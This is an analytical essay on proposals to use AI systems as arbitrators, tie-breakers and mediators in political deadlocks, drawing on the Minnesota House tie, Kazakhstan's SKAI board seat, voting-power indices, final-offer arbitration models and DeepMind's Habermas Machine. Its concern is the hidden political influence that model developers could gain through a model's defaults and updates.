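# AI as Arbiter of Political Deadlock and the Power of Its Developers

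## Deadlock, third parties and what AI has been asked to do

A political deadlock occurs when the rules require a decision or an agreement that no side can reach alone. The sides often turn to a third party: a mediator who helps them agree, an arbitrator who decides for them, or a chair whose vote counts when the others split evenly. In recent years governments, companies and researchers have proposed AI systems for these roles, and in a few places have installed them. AI systems are appealing because they belong to no party and can read every submission in minutes. But each has a developer, the company or state body that trains the model and issues its updates. If the model's answer settles a budget or a law, its developer may hold political power that nobody voted to give it and that the parties cannot see.

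### Two deadlocks

In November 2024 Minnesota voters elected 67 Republicans and 67 Democrats (known there as the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, or DFL) to the state's 134-seat House of Representatives. It was the second tie in the state's history and the first in 45 years, according to Eden Prairie Local News. By December the two parties had a plan for sharing power, but then a judge ruled that one of the Democrats, Curtis Johnson, did not live in the district he had won. That left the Republicans with a 67–66 lead until a special election in March, and they threatened to use it to take the speakership and every committee for two years. In response, all 66 Democrats boycotted the chamber from 14 January 2025, and the Republicans could not organise it alone because the state Supreme Court held that the House needs 68 members for a quorum (Minnesota House of Representatives, *House DFL, Republicans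 strike power-sharing deal*, 2025).

The boycott lasted a little over three weeks. Under the agreement that ended it, the Republican Lisa Demuth became speaker for the full two-year term, and Republicans promised to seat Brad Tabke, a Democrat who had won his race by 14 votes. If the March election restored the tie, committees would have equal numbers and a co-chair from each party, except for a new committee on fraud, where Republicans would keep a 5–3 majority. Members elected Demuth on a party-line vote of 67 to 65 and adopted the agreement by 130 to 2, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Full House convenes for first time in 2025, elects Demuth speaker* (2025). The tie returned in March, and from then on every bill needed at least one vote from the other party, because nothing could pass without 68 votes (KAXE, 2025). The deadlock ended only when the Democrats won the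 House outright in November 2026, which ended two years of divided government, according to CBS News' *Dems flips Minnesota House, ending divided government and delivering DFL trifecta 2.0* (2026).

The United States Congress can deadlock even when one party has a clear majority. Senate rules require three-fifths of senators, normally 60 of 100, to close debate on most bills, so a majority party with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from its opponents to fund the government. If it doesn't get them before the old funding runs out, part of the government shuts down. Gridlock had caused three shutdowns since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*. Another may be close, because funding expires on 11 December 2026 and neither chamber had finished the twelve annual spending bills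 at the end of November, according to Oliver Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The length of a stopgap funding bill was also in dispute. The administration had reportedly suggested that it run until 31 March, while some Democrats wanted February.

The two cases differ in what happens when nobody acts. In the Minnesota House, a bill without 68 votes fails and the old law stands. If Congress does not act, the old funding lapses and agencies close, which hurts some people and some causes more than others. The side that minds a closure less has more bargaining power. A third party with the power to end the stand-off, even a perfectly fair one, would take that advantage away and so change who wins.

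### What a third party can settle

A mediator helps the sides agree but cannot impose an outcome. An arbitrator makes a decision that the sides have agreed to accept or must accept by law. A tie-breaker decides only when the others are evenly split, as in a 67–67 House, and need not be a person, since some tied elections are decided by drawing lots. The vice president of the United States breaks ties in the Senate. That power does not help when 53 senators want to close debate and 47 do not, because the motion is seven votes short of the required three-fifths and there is no tie to break. Resolving that deadlock takes a mediator, an arbitrator or a different rule.

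A third party's task also depends on whether the sides disagree about what existing rules mean or about what the rules should be. Minnesota's judges settled several disputes of the first kind in a few weeks: whether Johnson lived in his district, whether Tabke had won, and how many members make a quorum. Each had an answer in law, and a lawyer could check the judge's reasoning against a statute and a set of facts. But no statute says how a tied chamber should divide its committees, or how much a state should spend on schools. Labour lawyers have long distinguished disputes of rights from disputes of interests, because a third party who settles a dispute of interests has no text to apply and must either get a standard from the parties or supply one.

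Most political deadlocks are disputes over interests, where an AI system's judgment is much harder to check than in disputes over rules. If a model misreads a quorum rule, anyone can show the mistake by consulting the rule. But if it proposes cutting farm subsidies rather than public transport, the proposal may contain no mistake and instead reflect a preference the model acquired somewhere.

### The human remedies

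In March 2026 Paul Torkelson, a Republican in the Minnesota House, proposed preventing ties by expanding the House to 135 members. He would also cut the Senate from 67 members to 45, so that each Senate district contained exactly three House districts. Senators would have to abolish 22 of their own seats. The plan drew some chuckles, according to Hoodline's *Minnesota Lawmaker Proposes Expanding House and Shrinking Senate to Avoid Tie Votes* (2026). Zack Stephenson, the leader of the House Democrats, suggested that a tied chamber did not automatically mean the system needed an overhaul.

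An odd number of seats also does not always prevent a tie. If a party with a 68–67 majority loses one member to a court ruling or a resignation, the House is tied at 67–67 until someone fills the seat. A vacancy also set off the trouble in 2025. The extra seat does have the advantage that the deciding vote belongs to someone the public elected and can remove.

In The Fulcrum's *Arbitration Could Prevent Government Shutdowns*, the legal scholar Joseph Crupi proposed an arbitration panel for Senate funding disputes. Senate Democrats and Senate Republicans would each choose one arbitrator, and those two would choose a neutral third. The panel would decide whether a funding proposal fairly balances the interests of both sides. If at least two arbitrators found that it did, the proposal would go to a final vote, where a simple majority could pass it. The panel would not write a budget, and its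 ruling would replace only the three-fifths vote. Crupi did not want unelected arbitrators making national policy.

No law defines a fair budget, so senators would first have to agree on a standard. Crupi proposed that the majority should generally be able to carry out its funding priorities without causing substantial harm to the minority, and that the minority should be able to add priorities that do not significantly conflict with the majority's interests. He thought senators would agree on such a standard more easily than on a budget. He also thought the panel might help even if it never sat, because parties who know they face arbitration have a narrower range of outcomes to fight over.

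The weak point is the vague wording. Crupi conceded that any fairness standard would be subjective, and words like "substantial" and "significantly" leave a great deal to whoever applies them. If the two party arbitrators disagree along party lines about whether a cut to food aid does substantial harm, the neutral third arbitrator decides whether the budget goes through. Crupi gave no rule for what happens if the party arbitrators cannot agree on a third, which might well happen when the Senate agrees on so little else. He did not mention AI, but the neutral seat is where an AI system would look most tempting, since neither side would have to accept the other's ally.

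In both schemes people choose the decider and know who it is. Any AI version has to be measured against that.

### How far an AI's answer binds

Some AI systems in public life only advise, and anyone may ignore them. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposes public AI referees for online debates in *AI Referees Can Help*, to move people from asking whose side someone is on to asking what is going on. Yersain Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, reports that the Abu Dhabi investment group International Holding Company created a board observer post for the technology company G42's Aiden Insight, which follows discussions live and offers data and recommendations.

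The United Arab Emirates applied the same idea at cabinet level. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Its announced role was to provide analysis and technical advice, with ministers still making the decisions.

An AI that drafts compromises has a larger role. The parties can still refuse its text, but they argue over that text rather than their own. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group might endorse. Some mediators have also tried AI tools in peace talks.

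Albania's AI minister is harder to classify. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister who would oversee public procurement and rid it of corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with him, however much of the work the software was to do. The stated aim was also to stop bribery, not to break a deadlock.

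The next role on the scale is a voting member, whose vote counts the same as a person's. The one prominent case is SKAI, on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The role at the far end is the final arbitrator, whose award closes the case. The examples of this role are commercial, such as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for construction disputes, whose awards are reviewed by a human arbitrator.

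No legislature is publicly known to have given an AI system a binding casting vote. None of these cases involves an AI deciding between elected parties that could not agree.

### What SKAI's vote has counted for

Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company that controls much of Kazakhstan's oil and gas, uranium mining, railways and electricity. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026, according to Yulia Smolina's *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (2026). The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined that board on 26 September 2025. The following week, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a digital independent director "with voting rights". It would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance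 matters, according to Botagoz Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (2025). The news agency Fergana wondered whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

There is little published evidence of what SKAI has done. In the official account of its first meeting, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75 per cent on the year before, to 721 billion tenge. The account ends with instructions to management and mentions no vote by SKAI. The entry on SKAI in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* says that it has taken part in six board meetings and describes the documents it analyses and the computer it runs on, but also mentions no vote. SKAI has a formal right to vote, but there is no public sign that its vote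 has ever decided a question.

The membership dates in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* roughly show when SKAI could have broken a tie. From late September to 20 December 2025, the board had six people and SKAI, so the AI's vote could have broken a 3–3 tie. From April 2026, it had seven people and SKAI, so the AI's vote could instead have turned a 4–3 decision into a 4–4 tie. Nobody seems to have designed the seat as a tie-breaker.

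Its legal standing is doubtful too. Under Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies, only a natural person may be a director. In its answer to an association of minority shareholders, the fund relied on a different provision, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members whom the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, replies that this provision establishes who elects the members but not who is eligible. He also points out that directors may not delegate their work, yet human staff have to upload SKAI's papers and would have to sign its ballot in an absentee vote. He finds it unclear whether such a ballot would count towards a quorum. He advises investors to get written assurances against losses in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

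The fund has described SKAI's role inconsistently. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but its board report lists SKAI simply as a member and counts four independent directors, all human. The exchange, KASE, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board "consists of eight people", a total that is correct only if it includes SKAI.

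Who builds and supplies SKAI is more revealing about power. Marabai reports that its base model is Alem LLM, which Kazakhstan created with Kai-Fu Lee, head of the AI company 01.ai. SKAI runs on a computing cluster at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, and the fund has loaded it with board documents going back to 2008. A board is meant to supervise management, but SKAI depends on management for its documents and on a portfolio company for its hardware.

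In November 2026 investigators detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and on 1 December Tokayev ordered reform proposals within a month, according to Smolina. The government decides who sits on the board and can remove SKAI as easily as it installed it.

### Who controls a language model

Systems like SKAI are built around a large language model, whose output depends on choices by its developer, its operator and the parties to a dispute. The developer first collects a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, the developer uses ratings and written rules to shape how the model answers. People or other models compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely.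 The developer picks the text, the raters and the rules. The operator, the institution that runs the model for a given dispute, then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the parties' material. The parties usually control only what they submit. Where neither they nor the operator have given an instruction, the model follows its default, which the developer largely determines. The developer can also issue an update, after which the same case may get a different answer. An operator with its own copy of the weights can decline the update, but one that rents access over the internet may have to take it when the developer retires the old version.

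### What would count as hidden political power

Hidden political power here means influence over outcomes that the parties did not grant and cannot observe. Much of the power in a deadlock is not hidden in this sense. Demuth's speakership gave her party an advantage, but it was part of the agreement that the House adopted by 130 votes to 2, and she used it in public. Crupi's neutral arbitrator would have wide discretion, but senators would knowingly grant it to a person whose record they could look up.

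Suppose senators put a language model in the neutral chair instead. They would be giving it the power to judge whether a budget is fair, without giving its developer any say over whether a cut to defence counts as "substantial harm" more readily than a cut to housing. The model might still treat the two cuts differently. No senator could tell from a single ruling, because each would come with sensible reasons, and the pattern would appear only across many similar cases. Such a pattern is a lean, a systematic tendency to favour one side across comparable disputes, whether or not anyone intended it.

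A model's political lean can come from the mass of text it learned from, without the developer wanting it or even noticing. It takes different evidence to show that a model leans, that its developer can set the lean at will, and that the developer has done so. Public argument about biased AI often treats evidence of the first as proof of the last. A developer that could tilt rulings without detection is a danger to the parties even if it never does so, because it has a power they never agreed to give it.

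An AI's answer does not have to be binding to carry this power. When an AI drafts a compromise, the parties see only the versions it writes. An AI adviser can steer a meeting by choosing which facts to present. The headline at SKAI's first board meeting was a 75 per cent rise in purchases from domestic producers, but according to the same official account, the number of producers with contracts fell from 516 to 497.

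## How much power a tie-breaker holds

In a House split 67–67, a tie-breaker would cast one of 135 votes, less than one per cent, but it can have as much influence as either party. Political scientists measure this influence with power indices, which count how often a voter's choice changes the result.

### One vote between two blocs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced the best-known index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, voters join the supporters of a bill one at a time, and the voter who brings the total up to the number needed is the pivot. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is the pivot.

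Suppose Republicans and Democrats each vote as a bloc of 67, a tie-breaker has one vote, and a bill needs 68. The three can join in six orders. No one can reach 68 alone, but any two can, because even 67 + 1 is enough, so the second to join is always the pivot. Each of the three comes second in two of the six orders, which gives each an index of one third.

The Banzhaf index ignores the order. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without them, and the index is each player's share of all the critical positions. Here the winning coalitions are RD, RT, DT and RDT. Both members of each pair are critical, but nobody in RDT is, since any two can win without the third. Each player holds two of the six critical positions, so the shares are again one third. Another version of the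 index gives the probability that a voter decides the outcome when all the others choose yes or no at random. For the tie-breaker it is one half, because the two parties are as likely to disagree as to agree.

The tie-breaker holds a third of the power only when the parties are exactly tied. If one party leads 68–66, it can pass bills alone and the tie-breaker's power index drops to zero. If a tied House gives the casting vote to one party's speaker instead of an outsider, that party has 68 votes and holds all the power. In *Analysis of powers in voting systems*, lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), a similar rule makes the largest member of a small committee a dictator.

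Shapley and Shubik warned that the people who design a voting system can build in a bias in power that they neither intend nor suspect. Crupi's proposed Senate arbitration panel is an example. Suppose that 53 senators vote as one bloc and 47 as another. Closing debate takes 60 votes, so each bloc needs the other and has an index of one half. Under Crupi's plan, the 53 could pass a budget with the consent of either the 47 or the panel. The majority would then be the pivot in every order except the two in which it joins first, giving it an index of two thirds. The minority and the panel would have one sixth each. Even a neutral panel would therefore take away most of the minority's power, and the minority's main protection would be the vague fairness standard.

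| Arrangement, with each party voting as a bloc | What it takes to pass a bill | Larger or first party | Other party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67–67 House, no tie-breaker | Both parties | 1/2 | 1/2 | none |
| 67–67 House with an outside tie-breaker | Any two of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 68–66 House with an outside tie-breaker | The larger party alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 53–47 Senate with Crupi's panel | The majority plus either of the others | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

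These indices describe the voting rules and leave out persuasion, side deals and control of the agenda. They also assign the power to whoever determines the vote, so if an AI system casts that vote by the model's default, much of that third belongs to the developer.

### Independent voters and referred cases

Without disciplined parties, a tie-breaker would rarely matter. If 134 members each voted yes or no independently at random, they would tie about 7 per cent of the time. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) approximates the chance that one vote among n is decisive as √(2/π)/√n, which is about 0.80 divided by 11.6 when n is 134. Gelman and colleagues also tested the random-voting model against American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates.

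A tied legislature with strong parties, by contrast, produces more ties than the model predicts. Suppose 62 members on each side always vote with their party and against the other, while the remaining ten vote at random. A tie then occurs about 25 per cent of the time. If nobody ever defects, every party-line vote is a tie. Blocs don't usually help outsiders in this way. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) analyses a nine-member committee in which each member has a 27 per cent chance of being decisive when all vote independently. If five members form a binding bloc, their individual chances rise to 37.5 per cent and those of the other four fall to zero. An outsider gains power from blocs only when they balance each other, and can lose it if a single member crosses the floor.

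All these percentages assume that the tie-breaker takes part in every vote, but an arbitrator hears only the questions that the sides have failed to settle. In the random-voting version of the two-bloc House, the parties disagree on half of all bills, so a tie-breaker that votes on every bill decides half of them. If the parties refer only the bills they disagree on, the arbitrator decides every case it receives. Similarly, the 134 independent voters would tie about 69 times in 1,000 votes, and an arbitrator that received only those 69 questions would decide them all.

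Referral also changes the kind of question that reaches the arbitrator. Courts can settle disputes of rights, so the parties would mostly refer disputes of interests, where a model's default has the most room to affect the answer. A lean with little effect across all of a legislature's business could therefore have a large effect on the small part the legislature refers.

### How an arbitrator shapes the offers

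An arbitrator can also influence disputes it never decides. This effect is easiest to calculate in final-offer arbitration, where each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must pick one of the two unchanged. In conventional arbitration the arbitrator can write any award, so each side has a reason to take an extreme position in case the arbitrator splits the difference. Carl Stevens suggested the final-offer rule in 1966 to remove that incentive, and Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes in 1975, according to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015). Some American states use versions of it for public workers who may not strike, such as police officers and firefighters.

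Suppose that two parties disagree about a school budget. One wants a low figure and offers *a*, and the other wants a high figure and offers *b*. The arbitrator has a private view of the fair figure and picks whichever offer is closer to it. The parties do not know that view, but they know its probability distribution, a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The low offer wins if the arbitrator's view falls below the midpoint of the two offers, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2. If F(*m*) is the probability that this happens, the average outcome is

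*a* × F(*m*) + *b* × (1 − F(*m*)).

The low side wants to make this average as small as possible. If it raises its offer by a dollar, it pays a dollar more whenever it wins, which happens with probability F(*m*). But the higher offer also moves the midpoint up by half a dollar and turns some defeats into victories, each of which saves *b* − *a*. That saving is worth ½(*b* − *a*) × f(*m*), where f(*m*) is the height of the curve at the midpoint. At the low side's best offer the cost equals the saving:

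F(*m*) = ½(*b* − *a*) × f(*m*).

The same reasoning for the high side gives

1 − F(*m*) = ½(*b* − *a*) × f(*m*).

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(*m*) = 1 − F(*m*) = 1/2. The midpoint is therefore μ, and the gap between the offers is 1/f(μ). A normal curve has height 1/(σ√(2π)) at its mean, so the gap is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. Each offer lies about 1.25 standard deviations from the mean.

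In their 1983 paper *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill worked out this equilibrium, a pair of offers that neither side can improve on alone. They found that for most common distributions the offers stay at least two standard deviations apart, and doubted that the procedure would bring the sides together as its supporters hoped.

The two offers depend only on the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. With a mean of $500 million and a standard deviation of $40 million, the parties offer about $450 million and $550 million. If the mean rises by $10 million, both offers rise by the same amount. Each side still wins half the time, so counting victories would not reveal the lean, even though the average budget is $10 million higher.

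If an update to the model raises the mean and the parties do not notice, they continue to offer $450 million and $550 million. The high side then wins about 60 per cent of the time, and the average award again rises by about $10 million. The lean costs the low side the same amount whether or not the parties know about it, but it changes the win rate only when they do not.

The change also affects parties that settle. The threat of a strike or arbitration creates a range of settlements that both sides prefer to carrying out the threat. Farber and Katz call this range the contract zone in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*. If arbitration costs each side $5 million and the average award is $500 million, both sides prefer any settlement between $495 million and $505 million. If the average award rises to $510 million, the zone becomes $505 million to $515 million.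 The parties then agree on a higher budget without the arbitrator hearing the case.

In the extreme case, both sides know exactly what the arbitrator considers fair. Neither will then accept anything worse, so every negotiation ends at the arbitrator's figure and almost no cases reach arbitration. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983) observe in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* that the parties are only agreeing to a foregone conclusion, though to an outsider it may look as if arbitration has encouraged free bargaining. AI could bring real disputes closer to this extreme. Parties cannot rehearse a case before a human arbitrator, but they can test hundreds of drafts on an AI arbitrator if they can use the same model with the same instructions. This would reduce their uncertainty and move their offers towards the figure the model would choose.

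### What the equilibrium assumes

The figure of 1.25 standard deviations depends on the assumptions that the dispute is about a single number, that one side gains exactly what the other loses, that both sides care only about the average result, and that the arbitrator's view does not depend on the offers. The most demanding assumption is that both sides know the full distribution of the arbitrator's possible views, and each knows that the other knows it.

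Other assumptions give different offers. Powers cites Dickinson's work showing that over-optimistic parties make offers that are further apart, and Wittman's, in which a risk-averse party makes a less extreme offer. *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* found the procedure very effective under a different model of the arbitrator. In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill later combined final-offer and conventional arbitration in a procedure that brings both offers to the median of the arbitrator's distribution if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. That would close the gap between the parties, but at the arbitrator's own figure.

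Pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police officers allow a partial check on whether one side's winning more often shows bias. A 1977 law made arbitration compulsory when the two sides could not settle, and Ashenfelter and Bloom studied the first three years of cases. Unions won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the final-offer cases. The same panel of arbitrators also decided conventional cases, where they could choose any figure, and in 1980 those awards averaged a rise of 8.3 per cent. Employers' final offers that year averaged 5.7 per cent and unions' 8.5 per cent, so the unions were much closer to what the arbitrators thought fair. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators had treated both sides' offers even-handedly and that the unions had bargained cautiously. The 1978 data did not fit, which they attributed to confusion in the law's first year.

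The conventional awards in 1980 had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so the equilibrium predicts that employers will offer about 5.6 per cent and unions will ask for about 10.9. The employers' average offer was close to the prediction, but the unions asked for far less than predicted. The comparison is rough because some of the variation in awards came from differences between towns that both sides could see. The share of negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49 to 30 per cent over the three years, as one would expect if the parties were learning what arbitrators preferred.

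Treating both sides' offers even-handedly is a narrow kind of fairness. Ashenfelter and Bloom could show that arbitrators applied the same rule to both sides, but not that 8.3 per cent was the right pay rise. An AI arbitrator could always choose the offer closer to its idea of a fair budget and still be biased, if that idea favoured one party.

Budgets also contain many items, so an arbitrator that must accept one side's whole package has to decide how much a bad figure for housing counts against a good one for defence. Powers models a two-issue dispute by assuming that the parties value both issues identically and know how the arbitrator measures distance. In politics, the parties often disagree about the relative value of the issues, so an AI system that weighs them takes a position in the dispute.

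### One model in many institutions

A single language model could serve hundreds of legislatures, councils and agencies at once. Suppose the same two parties have 200 disputes, each decided by a different arbitrator, and the arbitrators' leanings average out. Each party can then expect 100 wins, give or take 7 (the standard deviation, √(200 × ½ × ½)). If one model decides all 200 and rules for one party 60 per cent of the time, that party can expect 120 wins, again give or take 7. Over 2,000 disputes, its advantage grows from 20 extra wins to 200, while the standard deviation grows only to 22.

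Using one model does not in itself favour either party. If the model were equally likely to lean 60–40 in either direction, each party would still expect 100 wins before finding out which way it leaned. But the actual number would probably be near 80 or near 120, with a standard deviation of about 21 instead of 7. Human arbitrators who all lean the same way are no safer.

Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) argues that it carries risks even when the shared algorithm is more accurate case by case and nothing unusual happens. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased this tendency. When systems shared a foundation model,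 which is a large general-purpose model, the results depended on how developers had adapted it.

Running the same model several times does little to help. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong on the same questions. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that switching to another developer's model restores independence only if the two models do not share biases. Shared bias is hard to measure, partly because two models may agree simply because both are right, as when both say a House of 134 needs 68 votes for a majority. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of it can almost disappear when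 researchers change their baseline for independent answers or the models and questions they include.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the danger. Writing mainly about hiring, they point out that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs, so the same number of people go without one. Also, an applicant who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the winner has left the pool. They are more persuaded by the argument that relying on a single algorithm wastes the information that varied judgments would provide.

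Their defence is weaker for political disputes. Each dispute has a loser whether one model or 200 arbitrators decide, but the same two parties return each time and the winner stays in the pool. A small bias can therefore hurt the same party in one state after another. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and the arithmetic supports this if someone collects the results. In 200 disputes, 120 wins is almost three standard deviations above an even split. At the same rate, the favoured party would win about 12 of a single council's 20 disputes, which could easily be chance.

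### Refusing or overturning the result

Elected parties can decline to use an AI arbitrator or reject its decision, but how much this protects them depends on when they can refuse. If either party can reject an award after reading it, a bill passes only when both agree. The AI's power index is then zero and it is a mediator, though it may still influence the parties through what it drafts.

If the parties must commit before they see the award, each will refuse arbitration only when it expects something worse than continued deadlock. Suppose the low side prefers a shutdown to any budget above $530 million, and the high side prefers a shutdown to any budget below $470 million. The low side would refuse an arbitrator it expected to award $550 million. But if the arbitrator's average award moved from $500 million to $510 million, both sides would still prefer arbitration to a shutdown. The right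 to refuse therefore limits the size of a lean without removing it, and the worse a shutdown would be for the parties, the larger the lean they will accept. The right also protects only a party that knows about the lean. A party that understands the model better than its opponent can agree to arbitrate only the questions it expects to win.

The House's power to overturn the arbitrator's awards depends on how many votes it takes. If 67 votes are enough in a House tied 67–67, the losing party can overturn every award against it, and the arbitrator has no power. If it takes 68, the losing party needs a vote from the party that has just won. With strict party discipline it will never get one, so the right to overturn awards by majority vote is worthless in a tied House. If some members break ranks and the House overturns one award in five, the arbitrator still decides 80 per cent of its cases.

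What happens if the House does nothing matters just as much. If an award takes effect unless 68 members reject it, the arbitrator's decision stands in every party-line dispute. If an award instead needs the approval of 68 members, the losing party can block it and the deadlock continues.

Parties can also stop using an arbitrator they distrust. Ashenfelter and Bloom note that New Jersey's arbitrators earned considerable income from fees and that both sides had a say in choosing them, so the arbitrators had a financial reason to be even-handed. A developer that wants both parties as customers has a similar reason to avoid bias, but only bias that its customers can detect.

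## How an AI mediator drafts a compromise

An AI mediator's influence comes from choosing what the parties vote on. The best-studied AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on reasoned discussion among equals.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it. The participants never talk to one another, so the system works like a mediator who meets each side separately and returns with a proposal.

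A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it further on group statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second, smaller model then predicts how each person would rank the 16. It gives every statement a score for every person, and if two statements score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

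Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The researchers fitted these scores to rankings that real people had made in earlier sessions.

The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winning statement. It repeats this process to produce several statements, which the real participants rank. The system applies the same rule to their rankings to find the group's choice. Each participant then writes a private critique of that statement, and the system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the chosen statement. Participants rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

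Participants therefore see a statement only after it has beaten 15 others in a simulated election, which they do not see. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) credits this election, more than any other part of the system, with producing statements that groups endorsed.

### How the voting rule picks the compromise

Suppose that five council members disagree about a school budget and a model has written three drafts, A, B and C. It predicts these rankings:

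| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C |
| Two members | B | C | A |

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs. A beats both B and C by 3–2, so A wins. (If no draft beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of victories, such as A over B and B over C.) Another well-known rule, the Borda count, gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A then gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Both results are defensible, because A is the majority's favourite and B is the only draft that nobody puts last.

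Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of one draft can change the winner. This matters when a machine writes the drafts. Suppose the model adds A2, a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below it. With four drafts, a first place earns three points, and the totals become 11 for A, 9 for B, 6 for A2 and 4 for C. A now wins, although no member has changed how they rank A, B and C. DeepMind's researchers chose a rule that prevents near-copies from changing the winner in this way.

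No voting rule can select a draft that the model never writes. Without A, the members choose between B and C. B wins 5–0 under either rule, and nobody learns that three of the five would have preferred A.

An earlier DeepMind prototype, from 2022, used predictions of how strongly each person would agree. Its designers tried both maximising average agreement and protecting the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that such rules rely on strength of feeling being comparable between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. They also point out that a designer could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and they call this a transparent lever. That description is fair as long as the designer publishes the setting.

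### What the experiments found

The 2024 study had 5,734 adult participants living in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best, but they were not professionals. In 56 per cent of comparisons, participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still won more endorsement after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

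Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge, but those that preferred the human mediator's statement in a round did. This suggests that mediation brought people together whether the AI or a human wrote the statement.

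The researchers placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement to measure whose views reached the text. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But people's own opinions tended to move toward the majority, which gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority gained them in 20 to 26 per cent. A party could therefore win concessions in the wording while losing support for its position.

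The team also ran three weekly online sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not move. A model that favoured one side could cause such shifts, so the researchers checked whether opinion moved further towards "agree" in groups whose statements fell more often on that side. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive (0.11, p = 0.15), so a small bias remains possible. The test would also not detect a bias that worked by leaving compromises out.

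Later work on minority opinions is less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries of public deliberations covered individual opinions on one question about tariffs and one about AI. Every model covered minority opinions less well than other opinions. The Habermas Machine may have done better because its groups were small and its participants could object to the first draft.

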